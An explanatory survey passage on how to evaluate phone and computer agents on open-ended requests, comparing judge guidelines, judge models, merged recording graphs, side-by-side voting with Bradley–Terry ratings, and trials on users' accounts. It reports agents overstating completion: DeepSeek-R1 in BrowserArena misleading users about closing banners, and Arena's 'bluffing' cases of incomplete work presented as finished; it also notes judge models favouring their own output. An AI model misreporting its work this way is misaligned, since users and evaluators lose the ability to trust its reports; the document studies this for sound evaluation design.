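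## How can open-ended requests on any app be evaluated?

People often ask for help without saying what a correct result would be. Sui and colleagues give the example "Help me find a place to take the kids on the weekend." A museum, a park and a swimming pool could all be good answers. The agent might look in a map app, a ticket shop or a group chat with other parents, so a tester can't write rules in advance about particular buttons. Nobody has recorded a successful run either, because the request is new.

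Even a long list of tasks with prepared checks leaves out most open-ended requests. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) bases its tasks on what users want to achieve rather than on what each app can do, which brings it closer to everyday use, but someone still has to write every task in advance. Open-domain evaluation accepts any reasonable request on any app, without a separate program to check whether each one was completed. The table compares five ways to do this.

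| Method | What testers prepare | Who judges | What others can repeat | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written guideline | A few conditions per request | A judge model | Judging the recordings | The guideline leaves out something the user cares about |
| No preparation per request | One general instruction | A judge model | Judging the recordings | The judge applies different standards to different runs |
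| Merged recordings | Several recorded attempts per request | Mostly a program | The whole test, if it uses recorded screens | A good answer fails because nobody recorded it |
| Side-by-side votes | Two agents with the same starting state | The user, or other voters | Judging the recordings and calculating the ranking | A wrong but attractive result wins |
| Trials on users' own accounts | Consent and safeguards | The account's owner | Mainly the analysis | Every run starts from a different state |

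### Writing a guideline for each request

For the weekend request, a guideline like those in AndroidDaily could require the agent to name a place that suits children and find evidence that it is open on Saturday or Sunday. It could also forbid buying tickets or messaging anyone. These conditions don't mention any app, so they work whether the agent uses a map or searches a ticket shop. Sui and colleagues designed GRADE so that other testers can add requests and apps without changing the software.

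However, the test then depends on how the tester interprets the request. One tester might require the place to be within half an hour of home, and another might not. Adding such conditions could change the score considerably. All 12 agents on AndroidDaily did worse on tasks with three or more conditions than on tasks with fewer. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 69.4% to 58.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 74.2% to 50.0%. Tasks with more conditions may also be harder in other ways, so the conditions may not explain the whole drop.

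Testers can write the guideline before any agent runs, so that they don't fit it to one agent's answer. But they still don't know the children's ages. They could invent a family and give its details to both the agent and the judge, but the request would then be less open than what a parent would type.

### Leaving the standard to the judge

A tester can also give a judge model the same general instructions for every request and let it decide what counts as success. The judge in SPA-Bench is similar, but for single-app tasks it relies on key words, which nobody could choose in advance for the weekend request.

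A strong judge model may not always need a guideline, since GRADE did almost as well without one on AndroidDaily's 100 hard-to-read recordings. A guideline may help more when the screens are easy to read but the request is unclear.

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models on users' own requests. For 25 requests, the user compared two agents' results and picked one or called it a tie. GPT-4o and o4-mini then judged the same pairs from the agents' written records and an animation of their screens. GPT-4o agreed with the user in 68% of cases and o4-mini in 58%.

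The researchers conclude that judge models fall well short of people. When new people judged the same results, their majority verdict matched the original user's in only 63.2% of cases, slightly less often than GPT-4o's did. But most of these disagreements were about whether to call a tie. When ties were excluded, the majority chose the same agent as the user every time.

GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it was given only the written records and fell to 48% when it was given only the animations. The rise amounts to about three of the 25 requests, and it doesn't prove that the written records made GPT-4o more accurate, since a confident report could have persuaded both the user and the model.

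Judge models may also favour their own work. Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, found in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

The judge might also require proof of opening hours from one agent but not from the next. A tester can make this less likely by having the model write its criteria once, before it sees any run, and then using them as the guideline for every agent.

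### Merging recorded attempts into a graph

If people have recorded several successful attempts at a request, software can combine them into a graph. *MobiFlow* (2026) does this for 240 tasks in 20 phone apps.

Suppose two people look for a place to take the children in a map app:

- The first uses the search box, opens a museum from the list of results, and taps "Hours".
- The second uses the "Family" category, opens the same museum from the list, and scrolls down to the opening hours.

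Both recordings contain the list of results and the museum's page. People or a model give matching screens the same label, and software merges them. The merged museum page accepts both the tap and the scroll. There are two ways to reach the list and two ways to get from the museum's page to its opening hours, so the two recordings provide four complete routes.

During the test, the agent moves through the recorded screens. If it does something that isn't in the graph, the screen stays the same, goes blank or shows a message. The agent can follow its own combination of recorded steps, whereas MobiBench always continues along one recorded route.

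The graph stays small because it covers only the steps that matter to the task. Across 30 popular apps, a screen had an average of 55.8 interactive elements, but only 1.7 were relevant to a given task. Over five steps, counting only the relevant elements reduces the number of possible routes from about 540 million to 14. Posting a comment on the social network Weibo takes about 15 steps, and seven recordings covered every valid route the team identified. Building and checking the graph took less than ten minutes.

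The weekend request has thousands of possible answers, unlike posting a comment, which has one clear result. No practical number of recordings would include every museum, park and pool, let alone every app that lists them.

An earlier version of MobiFlow, described in *MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), was more flexible. It used graphs of milestones, which are screens or actions that a successful run has to include. A milestone can require all of several earlier ones (AND) or any one of them (OR). For the weekend request, the agent might have to reach the page of a museum or a zoo and then see its opening hours.

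Software looks for these milestones in the recording of a run, including a run in the live app. It tries simple text matching first and uses slower methods, such as reading text from the screenshot or asking a model, only when necessary. An agent that reaches some of the milestones can get partial credit. The researchers also checked failed runs by hand. They acknowledge that a test based on recorded routes can wrongly fail an agent that finds a new route.

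A tester could avoid some of these errors with a broader milestone, such as "the page of any place that suits children". But text matching can't identify every such page, so the tester would need a model to judge each page. The graph would then work much like a written guideline with a required order.

The 2026 paper reports that MobiFlow's results match human assessments better than AndroidWorld's do, but it gives no agreement rate, so readers can't tell how often MobiFlow's result for a run is correct.

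### How votes become a ranking

In a side-by-side comparison, two agents attempt the same request, and a person chooses the better result without knowing which agent produced it. Nobody has to define success in advance. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents this way. Users wrote their own requests, and each pair of agents worked at the same time on identical cloud computers.

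Votes become a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent a strength, β. The probability that agent A beats agent B is:

P(A beats B) = e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB)

Software finds the agent strengths that best fit all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each agent. Suppose A wins 30 of 40 votes against B, and B wins 40 of 60 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. The model multiplies these to predict odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% chance, that A beats C, even if no one has compared the two directly.

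Wang and colleagues convert the strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess:

rating = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(e^β)

A 400-point gap in ratings means the higher-rated agent has 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, 1167, and UI-TARS-1.5 was third with 1092. The 75-point gap between them means Claude should win about 61% of their comparisons.

The model assumes that one number can describe an agent's strength. If A is better at shopping and C is better at planning trips, their order depends on how many people ask for each kind of task. The ranking is also only relative, so an agent can come first even if it fails most requests. Computer Agent Arena therefore also asks users whether each result was correct, and they said yes only 52.0% of the time even for Claude Sonnet 4.

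Anupam and colleagues ignored votes that both agents were bad because they wanted to measure partial progress. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a platform that accepts "both unacceptable" as a separate answer. Reporting the share of these votes would show readers when the winner was only the better of two failed attempts.

### Do voters reward appearance?

Correctness seems to matter most to voters, but it doesn't explain all their choices. In Computer Agent Arena, users judged 52.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's results and 49.9% of UI-TARS-1.5's to be correct. If they had voted only on correctness, and called a tie when both results were correct or both incorrect, Claude would have received about 51% of the points in comparisons between the two, but its rating implies 61%.

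Some of that difference may reflect real quality. Wang and colleagues found that users also valued partial progress, recovery from mistakes and sensible questions. An agent that asks how old the children are could give a better answer to the weekend request, but that improvement would not show up in a test that forbids questions.

But voters can reward only what they notice. An agent's confident summary takes seconds to read but may take several minutes to check. In *BrowserArena*, people who judged existing recordings took an average of 57 seconds per pair. That is enough time to compare two summaries, but probably not to check the opening hours of every place they list.

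The highest-ranked model in *BrowserArena*, DeepSeek-R1, was the only one that couldn't see screenshots. In a separate test of 80 tasks on the BBC's website, it never detected the privacy banner covering part of the page, yet it reported more tasks complete than any other model. Anupam and colleagues say that R1 misleads users about closing such banners.

This doesn't show that R1 won votes by making false claims, because the agent also received a list of the page's elements and may have been able to read the headlines without closing the banner. R1's first place is also uncertain, because with 109 votes and five models, each pair of models had an average of only 11 comparisons.

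### Three verdicts on the weekend request

Imagine that a parent of two teenagers submits the weekend request, and three agents respond:

- *Agent A* finds a children's museum in a map app, checks that it is open on Saturday and suggests it.
- *Agent B* writes a cheerful list of five places with photos and prices. It never checks opening hours, and its favourite, a water park, is closed until May.
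- *Agent C* finds a free robotics workshop for teenagers on the city library's website and checks that it takes place on Saturday.

The table shows how these results could fare under the guideline above, under a graph made from recorded visits to museum and zoo pages, and under the parent's vote.

| | Written guideline | Merged recordings | Parent's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Pass | Pass | Loses to both |
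| Agent B | Fail, if the judge notices the missing check | Fail | Beats A, and may beat C |
| Agent C | Pass | Fail, because nobody recorded the library's website | Beats A |

Agent A does best with the two automatic methods and worst with the parent, who knows that the children are too old for the museum. Neither the guideline nor the graph contains that information. But the parent may also vote for a closed water park, which both automatic methods could reject.

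Testers could combine the methods by checking facts such as opening hours and then showing the parent what they found. The parent's vote would then depend more on whether the suggestion suits the family. This takes more work than a simple vote, so testers might do it only for a random sample.

### Trials on people's own accounts

A test account lacks a real user's personal information, which could change the best answer to a request. A parent's phone, for example, may hold the school calendar, past ticket purchases and messages from friends. A trial on the parent's own accounts would show whether an agent can use this information.

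Agent Arena, a related evaluation run by Arena, scores agents on work that users bring to Arena's website, such as coding, research and planning, but not on tasks in their personal phone apps. Arena updated the methodology in November 2026. In one seven-day period, Arena counted 160,480 tasks.

The software randomly chooses which model handles each session, then compares the models' average outcomes, so users don't compare two results themselves. Some measures come from the user, such as whether they approve, praise or complain about the result, or accept a correction they asked for. Others track how agents use software tools.

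Random assignment would suit trials on personal accounts because a second agent never has to repeat a request while the first agent's tickets are still in the basket. But it needs many sessions because the two agents get different users and requests. If the measured success rates were 60% and 55%, the trial would need roughly 750 sessions per agent for the 95% confidence interval around the difference to exclude zero.

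User approval has the same weakness as user votes. Arena describes cases of "bluffing", in which an agent presented work as finished when it could have told the user that some of it was incomplete. A user who believes the agent may approve the result.

Trials on personal accounts would also need stronger safeguards than tests on research accounts. Participants could choose which apps the agent may open, approve each payment or message, and stop a run at any time. The recording could stay on the phone until the participant has reviewed it and agreed to share it.

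These safeguards would affect the results. If a parent stops an agent from buying the wrong tickets, the tester has to count the attempt as a failure, even though no harm was done. Participants may also avoid requests that involve money or private messages, so the trial could include too few of the tasks where mistakes matter most.

### What can another laboratory repeat?

A second laboratory can repeat how the first selected requests, judged the recordings and calculated the results, even though it can't recreate the parent's phone, the museum's listings or the agent's choices on a particular Saturday.

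Testers can make the selection repeatable by saving every submitted request, the exclusion rules, and the seed used to draw a random sample. Exclusions can remove much of the data. Anupam and colleagues kept 109 of 213 approved responses after removing those affected by outages, logging problems or invalid answers. Wang and colleagues kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes (64%) after removing invalid submissions and weak agents.

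The choice of requests can also change the ranking. Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 requests into those that resembled OSWorld tasks and those that didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the requests that resembled OSWorld tasks than on the others. A second laboratory could therefore repeat every calculation correctly and get a different ranking because its users made different requests.

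With stored recordings, new people or models can judge exactly the same runs. Wang and colleagues had three people independently label 100 recordings. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness. These scores show how much a result depends on the judges, but not how the agents would do if they tried the requests again.

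Stored judgments can also reduce the work of testing new agents. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset for agents that play Minecraft, contains 3,049 comparisons that took people 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. Researchers can compare a new agent with those already in the dataset without judging all the old ones again. On a live app, however, a new agent could win because the app has improved since the old agents were recorded.

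The rating calculation is the easiest part to repeat, as long as the laboratory publishes each vote and the code. Kovuru and Jannu distinguish two ways to calculate ratings. One updates two agents' ratings after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. The other fits all the votes together and gives the same result in any order. It can also remove a vote that someone later withdraws, which makes it better suited to a published ranking.

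### Which recordings can be released?

Recordings of the weekend request could reveal when nobody will be at home, or show messages from other parents. The account owner can agree to share their own data, but can't agree for the people who have written to them.

Removing names and faces may not be enough, because a combination of school, neighbourhood and weekend plans could still identify a family. But removing more details can make the run impossible to judge. If the researchers hide the family's address, nobody can check whether the museum is half an hour away. They could replace the address with a note such as "28 minutes by bus", but other researchers would have to trust the note.

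Cloud computers make recordings easier to share because the agent doesn't need access to a user's own device. Wang and colleagues released their dataset along with their software. Users can still upload personal files or write private details into a request, so these recordings also need checking. Kovuru and Jannu describe a system that confirms the user has agreed to publication before it accepts a request. This is better than asking afterwards, when the recording may already contain something the user doesn't want to share.

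Researchers who can't release recordings from personal accounts could keep them on a secure computer, run other laboratories' judge models there, and release only the verdicts. This works for judge models that can be downloaded publicly. If a judge model runs on another company's servers, researchers would have to send the screenshots there, and participants would also have to agree to that transfer.
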